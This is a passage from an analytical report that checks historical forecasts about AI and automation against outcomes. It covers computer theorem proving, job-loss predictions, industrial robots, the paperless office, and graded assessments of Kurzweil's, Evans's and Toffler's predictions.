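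Reddy's car was less ambitious, because a person would still drive it. He thought that sensors and a computer costing less than a tenth of the car's price could prevent 80% to 90% of fatal accidents. Most new American cars now have automatic emergency braking, which roughly halves crashes into the vehicle in front. But the drop in deaths Reddy hoped for had not happened by the early 2020s, when about 40,000 people were still dying on American roads each year, much as in 1988.

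### Mathematical discovery

In 1957 Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. Several results could count as the first success, and they differ in how much of the work the computer did.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to make neighbouring countries differ on any flat map. A computer checked well over a thousand cases, but the two mathematicians had devised the argument. Douglas Lenat's program AM, from the same year, worked more independently. It used a few hundred rules about what makes an idea interesting and rediscovered prime numbers and some famous conjectures, but found no important new theorem.

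The strongest early candidate for an important theorem proved by a computer is from October 1996. William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory gave a program called EQP a question about the laws of logic that Herbert Robbins had asked in the 1930s. After about eight days, EQP found a proof that good mathematicians had failed to find for sixty years. If this theorem was important enough, the delay ratio is 3.9. But many mathematicians would call it a neat result in a small field, and by the end of the century no program had won the $100,000 that Fredkin had offered for a major mathematical discovery by a computer.

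The results of 2026 are much harder to dispute. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a central problem about waves that had been open since 1991. If 2026 is taken as the year Simon and Newell's forecast came true, its delay ratio is 69 ÷ 10, or 6.9.

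EQP mechanically manipulated enormous numbers of equations, and AM applied hand-written rules of thumb. The models of 2026 learned from text and from practice on problems whose answers a computer could check. Simon and Newell were right to expect that a computer would need a sense of which steps were promising, but they underestimated how hard it would be to write that sense down.

### The scores together

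The other five Delphi products are less related to the six main abilities, but they help show how accurate the panel was. The FBI was acquiring automatic fingerprint readers by the mid-1970s, but a computer first came close to human accuracy at matching photographs of faces in 2014. In 1980 General Motors was using cameras to help robots pick castings off a conveyor at a Canadian foundry. A patient received a permanent artificial heart in 1982 and lived for 112 days, but no machine can yet permanently replace a liver. In 2023 chatbots began to offer individual tuition in almost any school subject, and AI systems that gather information from many sources and draw conclusions were common by 2025.

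| Predicted ability | Forecast | Deadline | First system to pass | Delay ratio | Wide use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | Simon, 1957 | 1967 | Deep Blue, 1997 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Universal game player | Delphi panel, 1973 | 1980 | AlphaZero, 2017, for three games | 6.3 or more | No |
| Typewriter for normal speech | Delphi panel, 1973 | 1986 | Microsoft's system, 2016 | 3.3 | Yes |
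| Spoken order taker | Delphi panel, 1973 | 1980 | Schwab's service, 1996 | 3.3 | Yes |
| Translation with 90% accuracy | Fifth Generation committee, 1981 | 1991 | Google's service, about 2016 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Automatic diagnostician | Delphi panel, 1973 | 1980 | PUFF, by 1980, or IDx-DR, 2018 | 1.0 or less, or 6.4 | Only for some tests |
| Extension of the doctor's intellect | William Schwartz, 1970 | 2000 | AI reference tools, about 2025 | 1.8 | Yes, in the US |
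| Automated road or test track | US Congress, 1991 | 1997 | San Diego demonstration, 1997 | 1.0 | No |
| Important new theorem | Simon and Newell, 1957 | 1967 | EQP, 1996, or OpenAI's model, 2026 | 3.9 or 6.9 | Not applicable |
| Automatic identification | Delphi panel, 1973 | 1979 | Fingerprints, mid-1970s, or faces, 2014 | Under 1.0, or 6.8 | Yes |
| Robot with hand–eye coordination | Delphi panel, 1973 | 1980 | General Motors, 1980 | 1.0 | Yes, in factories |
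| Robot tutor | Delphi panel, 1973 | 1983 | Chatbots, 2023, though not clearly equal to a teacher | 5.0 or more | Yes |
| Automated intelligence system | Delphi panel, 1973 | 1983 | AI research tools, about 2025 | 5.2 | Yes |
| Artificial organs | Delphi panel, 1973 | 1986 | Heart only, 1982 | 0.7 for the heart | No |

On a generous reading, four of the panel's nine prototypes arrived on time: the identification system, the diagnostician, the factory robot and the artificial heart. Only the factory robot was on time if the predictions also required recognising faces as well as fingerprints, diagnosing without a doctor and replacing more than one organ. The panel's dates were reasonable for machines that did one job in controlled conditions, but the panel described much more capable machines.

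## Did automation change work and society as predicted?

Computers did not cause mass unemployment by the end of the century, although some writers of the late 1970s and early 1980s predicted they would. Total employment kept growing, as some economists and officials had expected. But several of these optimists also expected the number of secretaries to grow, and it fell, as one of the gloomier models had predicted.

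### Forecasts of mass unemployment

In *The Collapse of Work* (1979), British trade union officials Clive Jenkins and Barrie Sherman predicted that Britain would have about five million unemployed by the end of the century if it adopted microelectronics, and up to 5.5 million if it refused and lost its markets to foreign competitors.

The forecast was wrong. In 2000 Britain had about 1.6 million unemployed, and the number of people in work had risen from about 25 million in 1979 to more than 27 million. The forecast had looked more plausible in the mid-1980s, when unemployment passed three million and factories were closing across the country. But a deep recession and a strong pound explain much of that increase in unemployment, and service industries later created more jobs than manufacturing had lost.

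In the United States the best-known pessimist was Wassily Leontief, who had won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973. His 1982 essay in Scientific American, discussed in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), argued that mechanisation and computing were displacing jobs. Leontief also compared workers to horses, which farmers stopped using once they had tractors. He didn't say when this would happen to workers, so the comparison can't be scored as a prediction.

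The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden wrote that traditional manufacturing and clerical jobs "will be decimated". The sentence appears under a heading about the next ten years in her chapter of Trappl and Vasko's *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (1983). American factories employed about 17 million people in both 1983 and 1993, and clerical employment grew. In Britain, where Boden worked, manufacturing lost well over a tenth of its jobs, though AI had very little to do with it.

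### Nilsson's argument that AI is different

People have feared labour-saving machines since the Industrial Revolution, and new jobs have always appeared eventually. Nils Nilsson, in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984), argued that AI would break this pattern. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and displaced workers moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. A machine with general intelligence could do the new tasks as well.

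Suppose a bank replaces its clerks with a program and uses the savings to offer financial advice. In the past, the bank would have needed people to give the advice. If a second program can give it, the new work creates no jobs.

Nilsson welcomed this prospect because he thought most people would rather do something other than their present jobs. The magazine that published his article printed five letters in response as *AI's Impact on Employment* (1985). David Drager of the University of Pennsylvania pointed out that after fifty years of great progress in automation, many more people had jobs than in the 1930s. He accused Nilsson of fantasy and said the workers displaced along the way would find little comfort in it.

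Drager's history is correct, but it doesn't refute Nilsson's argument, which depends on machines that match people's mental abilities. No such machine existed between the 1930s and the 1980s. Another correspondent, Robert Park, disputed this premise instead. He thought such machines were far off and would probably never exist.

Joop Schopman, from Utrecht, agreed that unemployment would be enormous but doubted that governments could pay for people to live without work, because the owners of fully automated factories would move to countries with lower taxes. Nilsson replied that Schopman had suggested no solution of his own, and that the real problems were income distribution and the rewarding use of time. If these were solved, he said, people would welcome unemployment. Rosenberg (1988), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, objected that nobody had explained how a capitalist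 economy would start distributing wealth to people who hadn't earned it.

Nilsson set no deadline for his main claim, though he reported that many AI scientists were sure machines would overtake people intellectually within fifty years, and perhaps within twenty. The twenty-year date, 2004, was wrong, but the fifty-year date is 2034. The growth in American employment since 1984 is therefore weak evidence against him, though it is good evidence against anyone who expected the computers of the 1980s to reduce employment.

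### How Leontief and Duchin turned technology into jobs

Leontief and Duchin made the most detailed forecast in *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986). They used an input-output model, which tracks what each industry buys from the others. A simple version has four steps:

1. Record how much each industry needs from every other industry, and how many workers of each occupation it needs, to produce one unit of output.
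2. Change those numbers to reflect the new technology. An office with word processors needs fewer typists but buys more electronics.
3. Take a forecast of what consumers, government and investors will buy, and calculate how much every industry has to produce to supply it.
4. Multiply each industry's output by the workers it needs per unit.

Step 3 solves *x = Ax + d*, where *x* is the output of each industry, *A* the table of purchases between industries and *d* the final demand. Step 4 multiplies *x* by the labour needed per unit. The model improves on a simple count of lost jobs because it includes the extra workers who make the computers.

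The result depends mostly on step 2. *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986) traces the assumptions about typing. Leontief and Duchin assumed that word processors would save 80% of a typist's time and that 70% of typists would have one by 1990. Multiplying the two gives 56% fewer typists for the same output. They also assumed that 24% of secretaries typed full-time and the rest typed for a fifth of the day. Typing would then take up 39% of all secretaries' time, and cutting that time by 56% gives 22% fewer secretaries.

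The 80% came from a short, unsigned article in a trade magazine. Another of their sources had found that word processors reduced labour by 20% in one research organisation. With that figure, the number of typists needed would fall by only 14%.

Leontief and Duchin ran the model with no further automation after 1980, with slow automation and with fast automation. In the fast version, the economy needed roughly a tenth less labour by 2000 than it did with no further automation. That was still more workers than the country was likely to have, so they added a fourth version in which demand was just low enough for the available workforce to meet it. They concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000, provided the economy adapted well, which is a much milder view than the one in Leontief's essay.

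The labour shortage in Leontief and Duchin's model was largely an artefact of the assumption that productivity could grow only through computer-based technology. Under that assumption, an industry with few computers needed more workers whenever its output rose. The model therefore projected that the number of farmers and farm workers would rise by 46% between 1982 and 1995. Hunt and Hunt noted that nobody really expected this, and farm employment changed little.

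*Computer Integrated Manufacturing and Employment* (Ayres, Brautzsch and Mori, 1987) identified an error in the other direction. The model left out the jobs that automation might create by making a product cheaper, which could lead people to buy more of it.

### What happened to office jobs

Clerical work is the best test of these forecasts, because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics also made projections for 1995. The table compares both sets of forecasts with the Bureau's household survey. The survey figures are approximate and start in 1983, when the survey adopted new job categories. They count cashiers as clerical workers, as the forecasts did.

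| Occupation | Leontief and Duchin, 1982–95 | Bureau's projection, 1982–95 | Outcome, 1983–95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clerical workers | −1% | +26% | About +15% |
| Secretaries, stenographers and typists | −7% | +24% | Down by about a sixth |
| Cashiers | +39% | +48% | About +36% |
| All occupations | +34% | +28% | About +24% |

For clerical work as a whole, the outcome was about halfway between the two forecasts. For secretaries and typists, Leontief and Duchin were much closer, though still too optimistic. Hunt and Hunt were roughly right to expect clerical jobs to grow at an average or slightly below-average rate, but they also wrote that the number of secretaries "will definitely increase".

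Hunt and Hunt had good reasons to doubt an office revolution. *The future of work* (1982), an article in the Bureau's journal, had suggested that word processors might raise the traditionally low productivity of office workers. But Hunt and Hunt found no such rise in the figures up to 1983 for finance and insurance, which were thought to lead in office automation. In a 1983 survey of 1,264 secretaries at larger workplaces, fewer than a quarter had a word processor, personal computer or electronic memory typewriter at their own desk.

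They also expected people to revise more letters if revising took almost no effort, and this probably happened. But once managers had computers too, many typed their own letters, which reduced the need for secretaries. Neither forecast had included this effect, so Leontief and Duchin were right that the need would fall, but partly for the wrong reason.

Leontief and Duchin expected clerical workers to make up about 11% of employed Americans by 2000. The actual share, including cashiers, was about 16%. Their forecast for professional and technical workers was closer, at about 20% compared with an actual share of about 19%. Office employment did eventually fall, from about 23 million jobs in 2000 to around 18 million in the mid-2020s, according to the Bureau's survey of employers, which doesn't count cashiers as office workers.

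The Bureau expected computer operators, who ran large machines and loaded their tapes, to be the fastest-growing clerical occupation, with 76% more jobs by 1995. Computers spread even faster than it had expected, but they needed less and less attention from operators, whose number had roughly halved by 2000.

David Roessner of Georgia Tech made a gloomier forecast for banking and insurance. The National Academies' *Technology and Employment* (1987) reports that his team thought office automation could displace as much as 40% of the two industries' 1980 clerical workforce by 2000. The forecast assumed that machines that read text and understand speech would be in widespread use by 1992, and that software would write itself by 1998. Speech recognition was still a niche product in 1992, and programs that could write useful software from a plain request didn't arrive until the 2020s. The number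 of bank tellers fell only slightly between 1982 and 2000, from about 540,000 to about 500,000, even though cash machines had become widespread.

Job totals also don't show changes in the work itself. Lumen Learning's *Computer Technology Increases the Demand for Some Workers* compares two editions of the government's careers handbook. In 1976 secretaries relieved their employers of routine duties, and most typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. According to the 2000 edition, the role "has greatly evolved" because of office automation and reorganisation.

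In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), the economist David Autor explains automation's effects on work by dividing jobs into tasks. Computers replace people in routine tasks that a programmer can write down as rules, which makes the remaining tasks, such as solving problems and dealing with the unexpected, more valuable. Someone who counts only the lost tasks will therefore overestimate job losses.

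### The moderate forecasts

An expert panel made the clearest moderate forecast in the National Academies' book. In the *Findings* chapter, the panel wrote that technological change would not significantly increase total unemployment, although individuals would face "painful and costly adjustments". The panel was right. American unemployment fell from 6.2% in 1987 to 4.0% in 2000, while the number of people in work rose from about 112 million to 137 million.

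In 1966, a federal commission had similarly concluded that mass technological unemployment was unlikely if the government kept total spending in the economy high enough. Government statisticians were more cautious. Mark (1987), in *Technological change and employment*, described three decades of the Bureau's studies and still called the relationship between technology and employment "by no means clear".

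The panel was confident mainly because companies adopt new technology gradually, which gives workers time to adjust, and sell more when their costs fall. It also argued that America would lose more jobs by adopting technology slowly than by adopting it quickly, because foreign competitors would take the business. Jenkins and Sherman had said much the same about Britain, but they expected the jobs to disappear either way.

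The panel was less convincing about who would gain and lose. It didn't expect new technology to change the overall level of skill the workforce needed, and found no sign that technology had made household incomes more unequal. Many labour economists later concluded that computers had raised graduates' pay relative to that of other workers, though they still disagree about how much of the growth in inequality this explains.

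The panel was right that adjustment would be painful for some workers, even if total employment stayed stable. More than a million experienced workers a year lost their jobs permanently between 1979 and 1983, and the panel estimated that 20% to 30% of such workers lacked basic skills. Those without basic skills tended to stay unemployed longer and to take large pay cuts when they found work.

### Industrial robots

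In 1983 Hunt and Hunt predicted that the United States would have between 50,000 and 100,000 industrial robots by 1990. They expected these robots to eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 jobs and create 32,000 to 64,000. This was a cautious estimate at the time, but the country had only about 40,000 robots in 1990, below even the low end of the forecast. It reached 50,000 in about 1994, which was 11 years after the prediction instead of 7, a delay ratio of about 1.6.

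Robot sales began to depart from the forecast in 1986. According to Rosenberg, American sales fell from nearly $600 million in 1985 to $475 million in 1986 and barely recovered the next year, although the economy was doing well. He blamed the machines' cost, exaggerated claims and unexpected installation problems.

Most robots of the 1980s were blind. They repeated a fixed series of movements, so a factory had to place every part exactly where the robot would reach for it and pay to rearrange everything when the product changed. In an early survey that Ayres and colleagues cite, companies thought that such robots could replace about 14% of machine operators, and that robots able to sense their surroundings could replace almost 40%. Forecasters who assumed that good machine vision would arrive soon therefore expected far more robots than those who didn't.

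The United States had more than 380,000 industrial robots by 2023. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2020) compared American regions between 1990 and 2007 and found that employment and wages fell in places where industries had installed more robots. They estimated the national loss at roughly 400,000 jobs. This supports the pessimists' view that robots would reduce employment in factory towns, but the loss was a very small share of the country's well over 100 million jobs.

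### The paperless office

The best-known forecast about office paper appeared in "The Office of the Future", a 1975 article in *Business Week*. Vincent Giuliano of the consultancy Arthur D. Little told the magazine that businesses' use of paper for records and letters should be declining by 1980, and that most record-handling would be electronic by 1990.

American consumption of printing and writing paper nearly doubled between 1980 and 2000. That total is a reasonable substitute for the amount used for records and letters, which has no official count. Computers made documents easy to produce, cheap printers made them easy to copy, and people found long texts unpleasant to read on the screens of the time. In 1988, Rosenberg still called the Office of the Future "long heralded but currently unrealized".

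Paper consumption peaked around 2000 and had fallen by more than half by the mid-2020s. If the peak marks the start of the decline Giuliano expected, the decline began after 25 years instead of five, a delay ratio of 5. Offices still aren't paperless, but most now keep their main records on computers.

### Leisure and life at home

Leontief thought the working week would have to get shorter, without a loss of pay, so that everyone could share in the new wealth. He set no date, but forty years later the standard full-time week in the United States is still 40 hours. Americans have mostly taken the gains from higher productivity as income, and those gains have gone disproportionately to the better paid.

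Boden predicted that automation would free men to work in caring professions such as nursing. Men made up about 4% of American registered nurses in 1983 and about 13% forty years later. Men did move into nursing, as Boden predicted, but slowly, and probably more because of good pay and changing attitudes than because of automation.

Boden also worried that people who worked and shopped from home terminals would become lonely. Working and shopping from home are now ordinary, though neither became common within the ten years her forecast covered. Other writers had predicted that people would use AI systems as substitutes for human company. Boden wrote that they "grossly underestimate the technological difficulties". She was right for the 1980s and 1990s, but by the early 2020s millions of people were talking to companion chatbots.

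### AI and jobs in 2025 and 2026

Recent data show little effect of AI on total employment and some signs of harm to young workers. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported on payroll records covering millions of Americans. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly.

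Other studies found smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours. In October 2025 Yale's Budget Lab found no noticeable disruption of the American labour market as a whole since the release of ChatGPT. Economists at the AI company Anthropic reported in March 2026 that unemployment had not risen systematically among the workers most exposed to AI, although companies seemed to be hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs.

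These results are compatible, because a company can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, and beginners are a small part of the workforce. It is harder to tell how much of the fall AI caused. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic were already cutting back when ChatGPT appeared.

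## How accurate were the futurist books?

The four futurist books checked here were often right about coming devices but usually wrong about how society would change around them. They are Christopher Evans's *The Mighty Micro* (1979), Alvin Toffler's *The Third Wave* (1980) and two by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). All four were widely read and made testable claims, but they are too few to show how accurate futurists were in general.

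### Evans and the microchip

Evans, a British psychologist and computer scientist, thought cheap microprocessors would transform daily life by the end of the century. The Centre for Computing History's *The Mighty Micro (1st Edition)* gives 2001 as the date for his predictions about libraries, working hours and retirement. Dunham (2023), a blogger who looked back at the book, lists many other predictions without dates, so the table uses 2001 for all six it includes.

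| Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A whole library in the space of one book | In 2001 a hard disk smaller than a paperback could hold 100 gigabytes, or about 100,000 books as plain text | Right |
| A wristwatch that monitors heart and blood pressure | Casio sold one in the early 1990s | Right, though few people wore one |
| Self-driving, collision-proof cars | Driverless taxis opened to the public in 2020, in one area; no car is collision-proof | Late at best, with a delay ratio of 1.9 |
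| A 20-hour working week for all | Full-time employees in Britain still worked nearly 40 hours | Wrong |
| Retirement at fifty | British men stopped work at about 63 on average | Wrong |
| Regular electronic referendums | No country adopted them | Wrong |

Evans also expected communism to fall, and by the end of 1991 it had fallen in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. But his television series based on the book claimed that theft would end once paper money disappeared, a prediction that Afflictor's *Who Wants All These Cheap Computers Anyway* calls naive. Fraud, much of it online, now makes up about 40% of crime in England and Wales.

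Gizmodo's *The Micro Millennium* reproduces a 1983 advertisement for the American edition. The advertisement promised readers that the microprocessor would transform their world by 2000, and said they might live to see toys that respond to speech, robots that cut the lawn and "ultra-informed machines programmed to solve world problems". A talking doll that recognised a few words went on sale in 1987, and Husqvarna introduced a robotic mower in 1995. The advertisement didn't specify which world problems the machines would solve, so that claim is too vague to judge.

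Shafer, one of the book's reviewers, made a better economic forecast than most of those in the book. *From Talking Toys to Talking Tools* argued that games and gimmicks, which many people dismissed, were a huge consumer market bringing in the money that would make the industry formidable. Video game sales later paid for the development of powerful graphics chips, which researchers then found were well suited to training neural networks.

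### Toffler and the electronic cottage

Toffler, an American journalist, argued that a "third wave" of change was replacing industrial society, as industry had once replaced farming. He gave few dates, but four of his claims are specific enough to check.

Toffler's best-known prediction concerns the "electronic cottage", a home where people work at a computer terminal. He wrote that if 10% to 20% of the workforce shifted to working from home over the next 20 to 30 years, the economy, cities, families and politics would change almost beyond recognition. In 2010, at the end of that period, only about 4% of American workers worked mainly from home. The share passed 10% in 2020 because of the pandemic and has stayed above it. The slow start doesn't make his prediction wrong, because it was conditional. But the condition has now been met for several years, and although city centres have lost office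 workers, American families and politics have not changed to the extent he predicted.

Toffler was more accurate about the media. He expected mass audiences to break up as people gained more channels. The three big American television networks had about 90% of the prime-time audience in 1980 and less than half by the early 2000s, before online video became popular.

Toffler also expected four groups of industries to become the backbone of the new economy: computing and electronics, genetics, space, and the oceans. He was right about computing and partly right about genetics, which has produced important drugs and crops. Manufacturing in orbit and mining the seabed had not become major industries by 2026.

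His fourth claim was that consumers would help to produce what they bought, for which he coined the word "prosumer". He expected customers to send their measurements to a factory and start the machines that made the garment. Kurzweil similarly predicted in 1990 that a factory would make and ship clothes within hours of the command "Make clothes". Levi Strauss sold made-to-measure jeans from the mid-1990s until 2003. Nearly everyone still buys clothes in standard sizes, so the forecast has so far been wrong for clothing. It fits online encyclopedias and video much better, since their users also write and film a lot of the content.

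### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil is the easiest of the three to score because he gave dates for hundreds of predictions. *Chronology*, the timeline from his 1990 book, covers the past and the future up to 2070. The table lists five predictions from the first book and six from the second, with "early 2000s" taken to end in 2003.

| Made in | Prediction | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
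| 1990 | A computer is world chess champion | 2000 | Deep Blue won in 1997 | Right |
| 1990 | Computers diagnose disease and make financial judgments | 2000 | Lenders relied on automatic credit decisions, but few doctors relied on diagnostic programs | Partly right |
| 1990 | Telephones translate between callers | Early 2000s | Skype offered this in 2014 | Late, with a delay ratio of 1.8 |
| 1990 | A "cybernetic chauffeur" drives the car | Early 2000s | Driverless taxis, 2020 | Late, with a delay ratio of 2.3 |
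| 1990 | A personal computer answers many kinds of query by knowing where to look | 2010 | Web search did this | Right |
| 1999 | Computers routinely connect to a worldwide wireless network | 2009 | Nearly all new laptops had Wi-Fi | Right |
| 1999 | A supercomputer performs 20 million billion calculations a second | 2009 | IBM's Sequoia, 2012 | Late, with a delay ratio of 1.3 |
| 1999 | People create most text by dictation | 2009 | People still type most of what they write | Wrong |
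| 1999 | Computing brings continued economic expansion | 2009 | A deep recession | Wrong |
| 1999 | A $1,000 computer matches the human brain | 2019 | Far too slow by Kurzweil's own measure | Wrong |
| 1999 | Fully convincing artificial touch is widely available | 2019 | Nothing close was on sale | Wrong |

Several of these verdicts depend on how much of the original text one includes. The timeline's one-line forecast about queries was right, but elsewhere in the book Kurzweil also predicted that the computer of 2010 would hold a conversation to clarify what the user wanted. Chatbots that could do this well arrived in 2022, so the fuller forecast took 32 years instead of 20, a delay ratio of 1.6.

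The 1990 timeline also repeats a forecast that American revenue from AI, excluding robotics, would grow from $1.4 billion in 1987 to $4 billion in 1990. The 1990 figure matches the market size Gill remembered and was about ten times too high. Kurzweil doesn't name the forecaster either.

The accuracy of Kurzweil's forecast about the brain depends heavily on how much computing power the brain is assumed to have. He put it at 20 million billion calculations a second. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compared this with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and could do 11 trillion, which made it about 1,800 times too slow. The graphics cards that researchers use for AI would be a fairer comparison. Two of Nvidia's best consumer cards of that year cost about $5,000 and could do roughly 260 trillion low-precision calculations a second, which is still 77 times too slow. But the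 iMac would have passed Hans Moravec's 1988 estimate of the brain's power, which was only ten trillion. Both men extrapolated the same trend in computer prices, and neither knew how much computing a brain does.

Second-hand accounts can distort a forecast. *'Human' machines*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of Kurzweil's 1999 book, put the brain's power at 20 billion calculations a second, one-millionth of his figure. Ordinary computers passed the review's figure well before 2019, so someone relying on it to score Kurzweil would have marked a badly missed forecast as right.

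### Competing grades for the same book

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and three as wrong. The first two groups make up 86%. In an even more generous earlier count, described in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he counted 108 predictions in the same book and rated 102 of them, or 94%, as entirely or essentially correct.

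Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, organised an outside assessment of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. He divided them into 172 statements and recruited volunteers from two internet forums (Armstrong 2013, *Assessing Kurzweil*). Nine of the eighteen people who signed up did the work. Each received the statements in a different random order and graded between 10 and 172 of them as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. They made 531 assessments in total.

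Armstrong gave Kurzweil two extra years, until the end of 2011, and told graders not to mark him down for obvious predictions. But he also told them not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt when the wording was ambiguous. They had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood, and whether believing the prediction would have helped that reader.

A second group of volunteers, on the website Youtopia, made 204 assessments under nearly the same rules. In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, and 34 graders made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages for that round.

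| Graders | Predictions for | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% correct or essentially correct | 2% wrong, plus 12% partially correct |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

The volunteers may have been biased, because they knew whose predictions they were grading, and people who answer such a request may be unusually sceptical of Kurzweil or unusually keen on him. Many statements were also hard to judge. In 2020 the 34 graders agreed unanimously on only five, which they judged false and which were all about virtual reality or artificial touch. Still, both groups that graded the 2009 predictions gave them half of Kurzweil's own score or less, and it would take a very large bias to explain that difference.

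Armstrong was right to think that even 30% was much better than chance, because a specific prediction can fail in many ways. But chance is a low standard. Anyone who followed the computer industry in 1999 knew that laptops were getting lighter and that a group of manufacturers had just published the Bluetooth standard for replacing cables. Comparing Kurzweil with other well-informed forecasters of the time would have been more useful.

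### Where the two sides disagree

Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 people would create most text with dictation software that was far more accurate than human transcribers. He graded this prediction "partially correct". Armstrong, who marked ten randomly chosen predictions himself before recruiting the volunteers, called it false.

Kurzweil and Armstrong hardly disagreed about the facts, but they judged the prediction by different standards. Kurzweil conceded that dictation did not produce the majority of text. He gave himself partial credit because the technology existed and was spreading. A dictation app had become one of the most popular free iPhone programs in December 2009, and he expected its use to grow. Armstrong required the amount of use that the prediction had specified for 2009. He saw people using keyboards everywhere and found that the software was still less accurate than human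 transcribers.

Armstrong's grade is the better one because "majority" has a clear meaning. The claim about accuracy later came partly true. Software matched professional transcribers in 2016, after 17 years instead of the predicted 10 (a delay ratio of 1.7), but it was not "far more" accurate than they were.

Other disagreements come from how broadly a term is defined. Kurzweil marked "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct by counting music players and cameras as computers. He had also predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing, and his evidence included a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. His claim that people would typically have a dozen computers on and around their bodies was "essentially correct" if one counted the printer and expected each processor core to soon count as a separate computer.

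He also judged his first book generously. In 2010 he listed among its accurate predictions a wave of democratisation "sweeping away the Soviet Union". In the passage he reprinted as evidence, he had written that the Soviet Union could either let its professionals have computers, which would open the way to free communication, or refuse and become a third-rate power. He had added that computers might instead lead to "efficient and effective totalitarian control". This analysis was perceptive for the late 1980s, but he did not predict that the country would disappear.

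Kurzweil's best defence is that his critics usually say he is wrong by decades or centuries, not by a few years, so a prediction that comes true three years late supports his view of the future more than theirs. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know the general direction of technology. However, three years matter a great deal by the standard Kurzweil sets in the same essay, where he writes that he began forecasting because most inventions fail when "their timing is wrong".

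### Devices, understanding and everyday use

Even by his own grading, Kurzweil seems to have been better at predicting hardware than machine understanding. Of the first 18 predictions in his review, all about computers, he marked 14 as correct, two as essentially correct and two as partially correct. The last two were about dictation and software that understands spoken requests. In medicine, he marked his predictions about electronic records and scanning as correct, but his forecast that diagnosis would almost always involve an expert system as well as a doctor as only "partially correct". That forecast continued a hope that had started with MYCIN, but in 2009 most doctors still diagnosed patients without an expert system.

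The pattern is less clear for 2019. In 2020, a reader commenting on Armstrong's results argued that Kurzweil had been too optimistic about hardware but much more accurate about software. Kurzweil had expected chips made of carbon nanotubes, and manufacturers were still using silicon. But speech recognition and translation apps had become good enough for ordinary conversation within the previous few years. Neural networks were also in wide use, as Kurzweil had predicted when many researchers would have dismissed the idea.

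The commenter's examples are sound and suggest that "hardware" is too broad a category. Kurzweil did well when he expected existing products to become smaller, cheaper and better connected, as Evans had with his library in a book, but badly when he expected a new kind of device, such as a suit that simulates touch. Machine understanding did arrive, but mostly later than he predicted. Everyday use was the hardest to predict in both decades, because people had to want the product as well as be able to buy it. By 2009, for example, a few military units had displays that projected images onto the eye, but hardly anyone else wore them.

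The two predictions that the 2020 graders rated most accurate were about society. The highest rated was that an underclass would still exist, followed by the prediction that privacy would remain a political issue despite strong encryption. Both were predictions that a problem would persist, which are usually safer than predictions that a machine will solve it.

### Two reviews of futurists in general

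In 2022 two writers assessed a wider group of futurists and reached opposite conclusions. One of them, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, had the consultancy Arb Research score predictions by the science-fiction authors Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine*, he wrote that he thought Asimov had done well, Heinlein badly and Clarke somewhere in between, and that he saw no good evidence that long-range forecasting is hopeless.

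A few months later, the software engineer Dan Luu was much harsher in *Futurist predictions*, giving Kurzweil an accuracy of 7% and rejecting the 86% figure. He found better records among people who used different methods. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by making conservative predictions and betting against people who had made rash ones. Bill Gates and other early leaders of Microsoft gave timeframes too vague to score, but they were remarkably accurate about which technologies would matter. Luu attributed this to their deep knowledge of the field and long discussions with others who had it.

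The two reviews mostly cover different people, so they don't contradict each other directly. Different scoring rules can also produce very different percentages from the same record. Suppose each paragraph in a book makes four independent claims, each with a 70% chance of being right. A grader who marks each claim separately will give the author about 70%, while one who requires the whole paragraph to be right will give about 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Related claims tend to succeed or fail together, so the real gap would be smaller, but it could still be large.

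The volunteers' estimate of 30% to 42% is the most believable one for Kurzweil's 2009 predictions, because they marked short statements under published rules and none of their reputations depended on the answer. Karnofsky's "fine" is about right for a record like that if the reader wants ideas about what might happen, but too favorable if the reader wants to know when it will happen.

### What is still due

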